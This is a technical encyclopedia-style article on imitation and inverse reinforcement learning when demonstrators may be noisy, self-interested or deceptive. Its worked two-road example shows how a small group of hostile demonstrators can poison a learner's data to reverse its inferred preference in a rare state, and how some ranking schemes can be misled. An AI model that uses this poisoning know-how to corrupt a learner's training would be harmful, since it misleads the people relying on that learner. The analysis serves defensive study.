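# Learning from demonstrators of unknown intent in imitation and inverse reinforcement learning

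## How machines learn from demonstrations, and what a demonstrator may want

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, acquires a behavior from examples supplied by a person or another system, the demonstrator. Engineers use imitation learning when a task is easier to show than to specify. Driving is the standard example, because most adults can drive but hardly anyone can write down how to trade speed against safety. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the part of the field that aims to infer the goal behind the examples, so that the learner can pursue that goal in situations nobody has demonstrated.

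The learner needs some assumption about why the demonstrator acted as it did, since a recording of behavior does not include the motive. Alipanah (2025), in *Vulnerabilities in Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Demonstrations*, observes that most IRL research assumes demonstrators act in good faith, even where it allows for their mistakes, although demonstrations may come from open or unvetted sources. For example, a company that trains a route planner on the trips of thousands of strangers knows which roads they took, but not what they wanted or whether some of them knew their trips would be used to train it.

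### States, policies and rewards

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. A state is the situation in which a choice is made, and an action is one of the available options. For a commuter at a fork, the state might be the weather and the actions might be taking the northern or southern road. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, such as "in fog, take the northern road nine times in ten". A reward function represents a goal by assigning numbers to states and actions. For a commuter in a hurry, the reward for each trip might be minus its length in minutes.

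The occupancy measure of a policy records how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. If a tenth of a commuter's trips are in fog, and she takes North on 88% of those, the pair "fog, North" has an occupancy of 8.8%. Two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same average reward under every reward function that depends only on states and actions, so much of the mathematics of imitation consists of comparing occupancy measures.

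### Copying the actions

The simplest method is behavior cloning, which treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) lists the steps: collect pairs of states and expert actions, choose a model such as a neural network, choose a loss function that measures how far the model's predicted actions are from the expert's, and adjust the model until the loss is small. For the commuter at the fork, this means counting her choices. If she took North on 88 of 100 foggy mornings, the cloned policy takes North in fog with probability 0.88.

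The known weakness of behavioral cloning is covariate shift, a mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the learner meets once it acts for itself. A small error takes a cloned driving policy slightly off the line the human drove, where it has fewer examples, so it errs again and drifts further. An algorithm called DAgger reduces the problem by running the learner's own policy, asking the expert what she would have done in the states it reached, adding her answers to the data and retraining. This works well with an honest expert, but it is risky when her intent is unknown, because the learner relies on her answers in exactly those states where it has no other evidence.

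Behavior cloning includes no theory of the demonstrator's motives, but it is not neutral about them. Copying is sensible only if the demonstrator did what the learner ought to do, and Gammelli and colleagues accordingly list optimal, or at least good, expert behavior among the assumptions of imitation learning.

### Inferring the goal

The same textbook contrasts the two approaches with a robot that has to cross a city quickly. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a particular intersection, but it has no basis for choosing a turn at intersections the expert never visited. An IRL learner looks for what the expert's routes have in common, such as higher speed limits or fewer stop signs, and can then prefer such roads anywhere.

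Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. They characterized the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. This set is large and always includes the reward function that is zero everywhere, under which all policies are equally good. To choose among the candidates, they proposed heuristics that favor reward functions under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. This preference is reasonable, but it comes from the researcher rather than the data. Assuming that the behavior is optimal does at least rule out most reward functions. Without that assumption, even opposite goals fit the same behavior, because the best possible behavior under one reward function is the worst possible under its negative.

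Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to live with the ambiguity. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R = w · φ, where φ might list miles on the highway and the number of sharp turns, and w says how much each one matters. The total reward of a policy is then w · μ, where μ, the feature expectations, holds the average total of each feature that the policy produces. Suppose the learner's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, and the weights have length at most 1. The two total rewards then differ by

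|w · μ(learner) − w · μ(demonstrator)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(learner) − μ(demonstrator)‖ ≤ ε.

The inequality holds for every admissible w, so the learner can do as well as the demonstrator without finding out which w the demonstrator had. The learner is not guaranteed to do better. If a demonstrator runs into the ditch once a week, a learner that matches her feature expectations will run into it about as often, whether she did so from clumsiness or on purpose.

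Matching features still leaves a choice, because many different mixtures of behavior produce the same averages. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settled it with a principle from statistics. Among all probability distributions over paths that match the demonstrated feature totals, take the one with the highest entropy, that is, the one that commits itself to nothing beyond the match. When each action has a certain outcome, this distribution has the form

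P(path) ∝ exp(θ · f(path)),

where f(path) is the path's feature totals and θ the reward weights. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and better paths are exponentially more likely. To find θ, the algorithm compares the demonstrated feature totals with those that its current weights predict, moves the weights in the direction of the difference, and stops when the two agree.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on road choice, using GPS traces of 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh that covered over 100,000 miles. They described each road segment by its type, speed, number of lanes and turns. On 7,403 trips held out from training, the most likely path under the model shared on average 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual path, against 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. The method coped with the drivers' imperfect choices, but it does not account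 for a driver who picks a road because of what the learner will infer from it. A refined version was still the most popular formulation of IRL in 2022, according to Gleave and Toyer's *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

### What β assumes

For a single choice the same idea takes a shorter form, which recurs in most of the methods that follow:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × reward).

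The inverse temperature, β, measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows, the probability of picking the better option approaches 1. If the rewards of two options differ by 1, the demonstrator picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 2 and 98% at β = 4. When an action has later consequences, the formula uses the total reward the action leads to.

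This model of individual actions differs slightly from the model of whole paths. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch of road. The path model gives each route a probability of one third. The action model splits the probability evenly at the first fork, so the lone route gets half and the other two get a quarter each. With one fork and two roads, the models give the same probabilities.

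Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, proves that the exponential form follows from a few requirements on choice. The central ones are that better actions get higher probability, and that the odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their values, not on what else is available. The proof needs at least three actions, because with two, any increasing function would meet the requirements. Pitis offers the requirements as rules for designing an agent, and whether people choose this way is a separate empirical question.

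Applied to people, the formula assumes that demonstrators know the reward and that their errors are independent of one another. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, a May 2026 paper on demonstrators who are themselves still learning, notes that a perfect fit to the formula would require perfect estimates of what each action is worth, so β describes someone who fails to act on a known goal rather than someone who has yet to discover it. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) imagine a commuter with three routes who takes A four days running although B is best. If the reward is known and fixed, the formula still predicts B for the fifth day with high confidence, because it ignores habit and treats past choices as carrying no information about future ones. *Human irrationality*, a 2021 paper, reports that treating systematic errors such as short-sightedness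 as random noise made the inferred rewards much less accurate, while a model with the right kind of error but the wrong degree of it did much better.

These rest on the assumption that matters most when intent is unknown, which is that the demonstrator's errors have no purpose. The formula treats any departure from the best action as an accident, and accidents become rarer the more reward they lose. It has no term for a demonstrator who deliberately chooses a bad action to get something from the learner. The assumption also appears outside robotics and driving. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), the standard way of training language models on human preferences also treats β as one fixed number for the overall noisiness of human judgments.

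A wrong value of β is a milder problem. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that behavior depends on β and the reward only through their product. A learner that assumes half the true β therefore infers rewards twice as large but ranks the options in the same order.

### Seven kinds of demonstrator

How badly the assumption fails depends on who is demonstrating. The main cases differ in whether the demonstrator is skilled, whether it shares the goal that the learner should acquire, and whether it acts with the learner's conclusions in mind. For each kind of demonstrator, the last column of the table gives a reason a driver might take the southern road in fog when the northern one is better.

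| Demonstrator | Skilled? | Shares the goal? | Has the learner in mind? | Why South in fog? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | Mostly | Yes | No | Missed the turn |
| Unskilled | No | Yes | No | Never found out that North is better |
| Differently motivated | Yes | No | No | Likes the view |
| Teaching | Yes | Yes | Yes, to inform it | Shows what a bad road looks like |
| Self-interested | Yes | No | Yes, to bend its choices | Lives on North and wants less traffic there |
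| Concealing | Yes | Either | Yes, to hide the goal | Does not want anyone to know where she is going |
| Sabotaging | Yes | No | Yes, to make it fail | Wants the learner to choose badly |

A single foggy trip by the southern road is consistent with every row of the table, so the learner needs other information to tell which row applies. The β formula describes the noisy driver. It can also approximate the unskilled driver if her mistakes are scattered. For the differently motivated driver, it may recover her goal quite accurately, but that goal is the wrong one for the learner to adopt.

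The other four demonstrators depart from the formula because their behavior has an audience. Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing*, illustrate teaching with a cook who makes sure a beginner sees her wash her hands after she handles raw chicken. She would not make a display of it if she only wanted to cook efficiently, so a learner that assumes she is merely cooking will misjudge why she does. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, study self-interested demonstrators. Several people with different preferences show a robot what they like, and the robot then acts for the benefit of all, so each of them may gain by exaggerating. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, covers the concealing demonstrator. It describes deceptive reinforcement learning as the mirror image of IRL, with agents that produce behavior designed to resist or mislead inference.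 Alipanah's thesis covers the saboteur and treats harmful demonstrations as a form of data poisoning, the planting of corrupt examples in a training set.

The self-interested driver and the saboteur can behave identically on the road, but they differ in what would make them stop. If the learner's cars stayed off the northern road for some other reason, the self-interested driver would have no more reason to make misleading trips, whereas the saboteur would look for another way to do damage.

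### Deception and error

A learner can arrive at a false conclusion without anyone deceiving it. Mahon (2015), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, gives the traditional definition, that to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Many philosophers therefore don't count accidents as deception. If a speaker mentions a talk on "Lewis", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and her listener expects one on C. S. Lewis, she has misled him, but on this view she has not deceived him. Deception also doesn't require a statement, as in Kant's example, cited by Mahon, of packing a bag as though for a holiday in order to catch a thief. Another version of the definition requires the deceiver to cause the false belief with evidence rather than by, say, operating on the victim's brain. That version suits demonstrations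 well, since a trip on a road is evidence about roads. Under it, someone who broke into the computer and changed the learner's numbers would be tampering with the learner rather than deceiving it.

It is debatable whether a learning algorithm has beliefs, but here we can use its inferred rewards and predicted probabilities in their place. We call a demonstrator deceptive if it chooses behavior in order to make the learner believe something false, whether or not the attempt succeeds. In the traditional sense, deception requires that someone actually come to hold the false belief.

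The noisy, unskilled and differently motivated drivers may mislead the learner, but under this definition they do not deceive it. Neither does the teacher, who acts for an audience and may exaggerate, but wants to produce a true belief. The concealing driver is harder to classify. Mahon argues that hiding a truth from someone leaves the person ignorant rather than mistaken, while others count it as a negative form of deception. The distinction between ignorance and error tends to disappear when the learner always returns a single estimate. If a driver hides her preference by taking each road half the time, such a learner falsely infers that she finds the roads equally good. Only a learner that tracks its own uncertainty could end up ignorant of her preference without being mistaken about it.

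### The two roads

A small example with fixed numbers makes it possible to compare methods on the same data. Drivers choose between North road and South road, in clear weather or in fog. North is truly better by 1 in both. An honest driver has β = 2 and so takes North with probability e² / (e² + 1), or 88%. The learner knows β and works backwards for each kind of weather separately:

inferred advantage of North = ln(North trips / South trips) / β.

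With honest data alone it gets ln(88/12) / 2 ≈ 1.0, which is correct.

Now suppose 100 drivers make 60 trips each, and 10 of the drivers are hostile. The hostile drivers want the learner to infer that South is the better road in fog. Fog is rare, and the 90 honest drivers make only 40 fog trips in total. Each hostile driver makes 54 trips in clear weather, all by North, and 6 in fog, all by South.

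| | Clear, North | Clear, South | Fog, North | Fog, South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 honest drivers | about 4,720 | about 640 | 35 | 5 |
| 10 hostile drivers | 540 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| All drivers | about 5,260 | about 640 | 35 | 65 |

In clear weather the learner infers an advantage for North of about 1.05, so the hostile drivers have barely affected this estimate. In fog, however, it concludes that South is better by ln(65/35) / 2 ≈ 0.31. The hostile drivers supply 10% of all trips (the contamination fraction, δ). Their misleading trips are only 1% of the 6,000 but 60% of the trips in fog. Honest drivers therefore supply most of the data overall, but not in fog, the one situation the attackers care about.

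The reversal depends on the hostile drivers choosing South deliberately. If 10 drivers who choose at random had made the same 60 fog trips, about 30 trips would have gone each way, and the totals would be 65 North and 35 South. The learner would still prefer North, by 0.31 instead of 1.0. Random errors shrink the gap toward zero, and only errors that favor one route can reverse it. The reversal also depends on how often the hostile drivers went out in fog. If they had done so only as often as the honest drivers, they would have made four or five fog trips in all, and North would have kept an advantage of about 0.65. Changing β does not correct the result, because South stays ahead at every positive value.

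Given the same counts, behavior cloning reproduces the proportions and takes South in fog 65% of the time. An IRL learner that then maximizes its inferred reward takes South every time. With honest data, the IRL learner does better, because it removes the 12% of slips that the cloned policy copies. But the same procedure that removes random errors also makes the learner always follow a modest majority of planted trips.

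A learner could protect itself here by assuming that weather makes no difference and pooling all 6,000 trips, which gives North an advantage of about 1.01. But it could then never discover that a road is worse in fog. Checking how often each driver takes the better road would make the hostile drivers look slightly more reliable, because they take it on 90% of their trips, compared with 88% for the honest drivers.

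## Why the same behavior fits opposite goals

In the two-road example, the learner inferred the better road from the drivers' trips by assuming β = 2. Suppose it had instead assumed β = −2, which describes drivers who usually take the worse road. From the honest drivers' 88 trips in 100 by North, it would have inferred an advantage for North of ln(88/12) / (−2) ≈ −1, meaning that South is better by about 1. More trips would not correct the mistake, because drivers with β = 2 who find North better by 1 and drivers with β = −2 who find South better by 1 choose North equally often. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

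### Planners and rewards

Their proof models a demonstrator as a reward function and a planner. The reward function R represents what she wants. The planner p represents everything that turns her wants into behavior, including her skill and biases. A planner is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. A pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner knows the environment and the demonstrator's policy π, which specifies what she would do in every state, so watching her would add nothing. The learner still cannot recover her reward function. Suppose a planner p returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for every reward function R. The same construction works for any π, so every reward function fits every policy under some planner.

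This is a worse problem than the ambiguity that Ng and Russell described, in which several rewards make the same behavior optimal. A learner can reduce that ambiguity by watching an optimal demonstrator in many different environments. If the demonstrator's rationality is unknown, more environments need not help, since a suitable planner can account for the new behavior too. In terms of probability, the learner needs

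P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p), summed over all planners p,

and it cannot compute this without P(p), the probability it gives each planner before seeing any behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann treat this as a case of David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

### Three explanations that always fit

A learner can't rule out contrived explanations, such as a planner that ignores its input, by preferring simpler ones, because the contrived explanations are among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three "degenerate" pairs of planner and reward that fit any policy. The table applies them to a driver who, like the hostile drivers, takes North in clear weather and South in fog.

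| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies about the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns her policy for any reward | Zero everywhere | She wants nothing and drives this way regardless |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She dislikes everything she does and does it anyway |

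The anti-greedy pair is the greedy pair with both signs reversed, and any pair can be reversed in the same way. If we define the negative of a planner by (−p)(R) = p(−R), then (−p)(−R) = p(R), because the two minus signs cancel. So whatever the true explanation of a demonstrator's behavior, one with the opposite goal fits equally well. The calculation with β = −2 is an example.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

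Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Applying p to R produces the policy, so no compatible pair (p, R) can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. The degenerate pairs come close to this minimum. The greedy pair, for example, needs only the program for the policy and a few lines that assign a reward of 1 to actions matching the policy and search for the action with the highest reward. Reversing the signs of a pair also takes only a few extra symbols, so (p, R) and (−p, −R) have nearly the same length. A learner that favors short explanations will therefore give them similar probabilities at the start, and no observation will change the ratio, because both pairs predict the same behavior.

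These results depend on the programming language. One could design a language in which the true pair is the single symbol "0" and every other pair takes millions of symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the proof to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as negation and search are short, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. This gap in the argument doesn't help the learner much, because choosing a language that makes rational planners short builds the missing assumption into the language. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem either.

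The further claim that the true explanation is much more complex than the degenerate ones is a conjecture, supported by informal evidence. A faithful account of a person would have to state the size of each of her biases. In one cited experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The account would also have to separate preferences from mistakes, and people disagree about which is which. Americans and Indians, for instance, explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. A short rule could still account for all of this, though nobody has found one. The sign reversal does not depend on the conjecture, and it alone prevents the learner from telling a goal from its opposite.

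### What the learner can lose

Even a cautious learner can have high regret, which is the reward it loses compared with the best policy for the demonstrator's true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues about corrupted rewards. The theorem implies that for every policy the learner might follow, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible.

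The two-road example shows where the half comes from. Let rewards run from −1 to 1, so the largest possible loss is 2. If one road is worth 1 and the other −1, a learner that always takes North loses 2 when South is better, while one that tosses a coin loses 1 on average whichever road is better. No policy has a smaller worst-case loss than the coin toss, even though it ignores the demonstrations.

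### Deceivers and anti-rational drivers

The hostile drivers' 60 fog trips by South fit a competent driver who prefers South. They also fit an anti-rational driver, who prefers North and acts against her own preference. In the example, both explanations are wrong. The hostile drivers know that North is better, but their reward has an extra term:

reward = value of the road taken + b × (1 if the learner concludes that South is better in fog, otherwise 0).

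The honest drivers made 35 fog trips by North and 5 by South, so 31 planted trips put South ahead, 36 to 35. Each planted trip is 1 worse for the group than a trip by North. If the false conclusion is worth more than 31 to the group, planting those trips is rational, and the remaining 29 are a margin of safety. The anti-rational driver takes the same loss but gains nothing in return.

To model the deceiver as rational, the learner must include its own data among the states she cares about. Otherwise, it can explain her fog trips only as a preference for South or a planning error.

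The explanations predict different behavior on trips that the driver believes nobody is recording. An anti-rational driver still takes South in fog, whereas the deceiver goes back to North. Secretly recorded trips would therefore distinguish the two, but the theorem would still hold. The openly and secretly recorded trips together form a larger policy, which also fits a pair with opposite signs, namely a driver who hates misleading the learner and always acts against her own wishes.

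### When the model is only slightly wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann allow any planner. Practical methods fix the planner in advance, usually as the β formula or its maximum entropy relative, and rely on it being close to the truth. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) distinguish two remaining problems: partial identifiability, where several rewards fit the behavior even though the learner has the right model, and misspecification, where the model itself is wrong.

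Their definition of misspecification uses two planners, f and g, which are functions from rewards to policies. The demonstrator has the true reward R* and follows g, so the learner sees the policy g(R*). The learner assumes f and looks for a reward R′ such that f(R′) = g(R*). If f and g differ, the model is misspecified. The learner can't detect this from the fit, since R′ reproduces the behavior exactly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the same point about maximum entropy methods, where a wrong model still yields a well-defined reward, but not necessarily the demonstrator's.

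Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors are harmless. They found that a model that assumes perfectly optimal behavior tolerates no error. The β formula tolerates a wrong value of β, as long as it is positive. It also identifies the best policy for any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and, in each state, takes the best action most often. The pooled drivers meet this condition in clear weather, when 89% of trips go by North, but not in fog, when 65% go by South. The attack works by breaking this condition in a single state.

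These results treat a learned reward as either equivalent to the true one or not. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures degrees of error with a distance called STARC. It is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies the same way, 1 when they rank them in opposite ways, and about 0.5 when they are unrelated. The paper calls f "ε-robust" to g if R₁ and R₂ are within ε of each other whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂). Three side conditions exclude special cases, and one of them is that f must be able to produce every policy that g can.

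The β formula fails this test. However small a deviation in behavior one allows, some demonstrators within that limit lead the learner to infer a reward that is almost as wrong as possible. This is because opposite preferences can produce nearly the same behavior. On the two roads with β = 2, a driver for whom North is better by 0.01 takes North 50.5% of the time, and a driver with the opposite preference takes it 49.5% of the time, a difference of only one percentage point. Excluding small rewards does not help, because rewards of 100.01 for North and 100 for South are large but reflect the same slight preference.

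This result is less alarming for the drivers than it sounds. STARC measures error relative to what is at stake, but a learner that gets a preference of 0.01 backwards loses only 0.01 per trip. When North is better by 1, a shift from 88% to 87% lowers the estimate only from 1.0 to 0.95.

Errors about how much a demonstrator values the future are harder to dismiss. Suppose drivers can go home directly or through a town, and a second reward function differs from the first only by adding 95 for entering the town and subtracting 100 for leaving it one step later. A driver with a discount factor of 0.95 values the next step at 0.95 of the present one, so the change is worth 95 − 0.95 × 100 = 0 to her and she behaves the same under both rewards. For a driver with a discount factor of 0.90, the change makes the detour better by 95 − 90 = 5. Multiplying both numbers by a large enough factor can make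 this difference as large as one likes, even if the two discount factors are nearly equal. Skalse and Abate prove that a learner whose discount factor is wrong by any amount has no guarantee that the distance between its inferred reward and the true one is below 0.5. The same holds for a learner that is slightly wrong about where actions lead.

Behavioral research suggests that many people discount hyperbolically, giving extra weight to the immediate present. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, found that the behavior of such a person generally does not contain enough information to identify the optimal policy for them.

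### When errors stay in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they too begin with a negative result. When actions are continuous, as with a steering angle, they can construct a demonstrator who is arbitrarily close to the learner's model but still causes an enormous error in the inferred reward. This demonstrator differs from the model only in tiny intervals around the actions in the data, and she strongly favors those actions when her reward has a particular value. They consider such a demonstrator adversarial and unlikely in practice.

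They then prove a bound for better-behaved cases. Let θ* be the true reward parameters and θ′ the inferred ones. On average over datasets,

‖θ′ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D.

D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's real policy and the assumed one, over the states she visits. It is zero when the two policies are identical in those states. The constant c comes from assuming strong log-concavity, which requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downward by at least a fixed amount as the reward parameters change. Roughly, once an action becomes less likely as a parameter rises, it must not become more likely as the parameter rises further. If the assumption holds, halving D halves the bound.

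Simulation results were consistent with the bound. In three small grid worlds, demonstrators either underestimated how often their moves would go astray or cared too little about the future. The inferred reward gradually became less accurate as these biases grew. Hong and colleagues also asked ten people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and the learner had to infer where the pad was. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained one policy on all the recordings by behavior cloning and treated it as the true human policy. They then shifted the learner's model of the players step by step from near-optimal play toward this policy, and the error in the inferred location fell.

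This is encouraging evidence, but only about clumsy players who were all trying to land. It also covers only one path from a wrong model to the right one, and other models equally close to the truth might do worse.

The two sets of results rest on different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward fits the demonstrator's behavior best under the true model, which rules out pairs like the two rewards for the trip through town. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real problems. The two groups also measure error differently. A preference of 0.01 for North and a preference of 0.01 for South are very close as parameters but rank the options in opposite order, so the same mistake can be both a small parameter error and a maximal STARC distance. Skalse and Abate also require a guarantee to hold for every reward function, so a single odd counterexample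 is enough to rule it out. They acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards might make some guarantees possible, provided the true reward is still among them.

Averaging over visited states and assuming log-concavity both offer little protection against the hostile drivers. In fog, the divergence between the pooled trips and the honest model is about 0.78, but only 100 of the 6,000 trips are in fog, so the average divergence D is about 0.014 and the model looks excellent. Log-concavity fails if the learner has separate parameters for clear weather and fog, because it requires every action in every state to carry information about every parameter, and a trip in clear weather carries none about the fog parameter. If the learner uses one parameter for both, log-concavity can hold over a limited range of values, but only by assuming that weather makes no difference.

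A newer guarantee has a similar limit. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that if a reward close to the true one explains the expert's behavior, the learned reward works about as well in new environments as the expert does. The guarantee offers no protection if the expert takes South in fog on purpose.

### Assumptions and evidence from outside

People infer one another's goals every day and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not derive from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions because they concern what counts as reasonable behavior and which goals are likely. One is that β is positive, which excludes the anti-rational driver. This is a good assumption about most people, but the hostile drivers also rely on it when they expect the learner to read their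 trips as a preference for South.

A learner can infer less about demonstrators when it assumes less about them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* assumes only that the demonstrators' average loss approaches zero as they practice. In general, their behavior then reveals which action they prefer in each state, but not how they rank the others.

Another approach is to use evidence other than the behavior in question. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes training on examples of behavior for which the rewards are already known, so the learner can discover how this kind of demonstrator turns goals into actions. The method can handle systematic mistakes that nobody has described in advance, but it assumes that demonstrators behave the same way when the reward is unknown. A deceiver could act sincerely in the training examples and make her misleading trips later.

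The same action can be rational under opposite goals if the demonstrator's beliefs differ too. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a strong hand, he is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and think her cards will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and think he will beat her because he seems confident. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies the wider problem that behavior leaves open both what an agent believes about the world and what it wants.

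If Alice were a computer program, her code could show which goal she has. It might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call when that chance is above half, or estimate it from Bob's manner and call when it is below half. Anyone reading the code would have to trust that a variable named "chance of winning" represents that chance, and a human brain has no such labels. For the hostile drivers, comparable evidence might be a message in which they agree to avoid North in fog. If the learner assumes that the drivers meant what they wrote, the message would count against both a preference for South and a failure of planning.

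## Weighting and ranking demonstrations by quality

A learner can use judgments of how good each demonstration is as evidence from outside the behavior itself. If someone marks the foggy trips by South road as bad, the learner can ignore them without finding out why the drivers made them. Researchers designed most of these methods for clumsy demonstrators rather than hostile ones. Each method takes its judgments from a person or from an assumption about what good data look like, and the learner has to trust that source instead of the demonstrators.

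### Confidence scores

Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, assume that part of the data comes from an optimal policy and the rest from worse ones. A confidence score, r, is the probability that a given action in a given state came from the optimal policy, and only a small part of the data needs scores. They argue that scores are easier to collect than good demonstrations, because a basketball fan, for example, can recognize good play without being able to produce it.

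Let p be the occupancy measure of all the data, scaled to sum to 1, and α the share that came from the optimal policy. Bayes' rule then gives the occupancy measure of the optimal policy:

p(optimal) = r × p / α.

A learner that weights each example by r/α can therefore treat the mixed data as if an optimal demonstrator had supplied all of it.

Wu and colleagues build two methods on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). GAIL trains a classifier, the discriminator, to distinguish the demonstrations from the learner's behavior, and rewards the learner for behavior that the discriminator classifies as a demonstration. When the discriminator can do no better than chance, the learner's occupancy measure matches that of the demonstrations.

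The first method, 2IWIL, begins by training a classifier to predict scores for the unscored data. The classifier treats each scored example, with score r, as a good one with weight r and a bad one with weight 1 − r. The unscored examples make its estimates less variable. 2IWIL then runs GAIL with the weights r/α, using the average score as its estimate of α. Errors in the predicted scores carry over into this second step.

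The other method, IC-GAIL, avoids this by not predicting scores. It trains the policy so that a mixture of the learner's behavior (with share α) and the non-optimal part of the data (with share 1 − α) matches the full dataset. The match is exact only if the learner behaves optimally. IC-GAIL weights the scored examples by 1 − r to represent the non-optimal part.

In the two-road example, suppose a scorer gives every foggy trip by North a 1 and every foggy trip by South a 0. 2IWIL then drops the 65 trips by South. IC-GAIL uses them to fill the non-optimal 65% of the mixture, so the policy has to supply the other 35%, all by North. Both methods correctly favor North even though the planted trips are in the majority. With less decisive scores, North outweighs South only if its trips score more than 65/35, or about 1.86, times as high. Scores of 0.9 for North and 0.3 for South are enough, but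 0.6 and 0.4 are not.

Wu and colleagues tested 2IWIL and IC-GAIL on simulated robots. An optimal policy and two partly trained ones each supplied a third of the data, and a fifth of the examples had scores. Both methods did much better than GAIL trained on all the data without scores. They also beat a weighted version of GAIL trained on only the scored examples. IC-GAIL learned more slowly than 2IWIL.

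A classifier that the researchers had trained on the demonstrations provided the scores, instead of people. When the researchers added random noise to these scores on one task, both methods still worked well. The experiment did not include the more dangerous case of a scorer who consistently overrates one option, such as South.

### Rankings

People often find it easier to say which of two trips was better than to put a number on either. T-REX, a method from 2019, learns a reward function from such comparisons. It takes pairs of trajectories, or parts of them, from a ranked set and adjusts the reward function R to make the given ranking likely under the formula

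P(A ranks above B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

This is the β formula with two trajectories as the options and β = 1. A reinforcement learning algorithm then looks for the policy with the highest learned reward.

A policy learned from ranked demonstrations can be better than any of them. Suppose three commutes pass six, four and two red lights, and a passenger ranks them in that order from worst to best. A reward function that subtracts a point per red light fits the ranking, and it also scores a route with no red lights higher than all three. Wang, Du and Xu (2023) note in *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* that T-REX needs an accurate ranking but no optimal trajectories. T-REX can also extrapolate in the wrong direction. If the better commutes also happened to be longer, it might learn to reward longer routes.

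T-REX does not account for how often demonstrators did something. If the ranking correctly puts North above South in fog, it makes no difference whether the hostile drivers plant 60 trips or 6,000. But the honest drivers' trips can't correct a wrong ranking, so T-REX has to assume that most comparisons, rather than most trips, are honest.

The result also depends on whether the ranker compares trips or drivers. An accurate ranking of single foggy trips exposes the hostile drivers, but an equally accurate ranking of drivers by their whole records places them above the others, because their records are slightly better overall. From that second ranking, T-REX could learn that taking South in fog is a sign of good driving.

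Bad demonstrations can also be useful once somebody has identified them. LEOPARD, a method that Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) describe in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, assumes that demonstrations labeled good are better than the learner's current behavior and that those labeled bad are worse. If the 60 planted trips were correctly labeled bad, they would become evidence against South. The paper proves that if the training loss is low enough, the learned reward never disagrees with the feedback, even if the feedback is false. In one test environment, the learner's own behavior could easily be as bad as the bad demonstrations, so Brown and colleagues left out the comparison between the two.

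### Making a ranking out of noise

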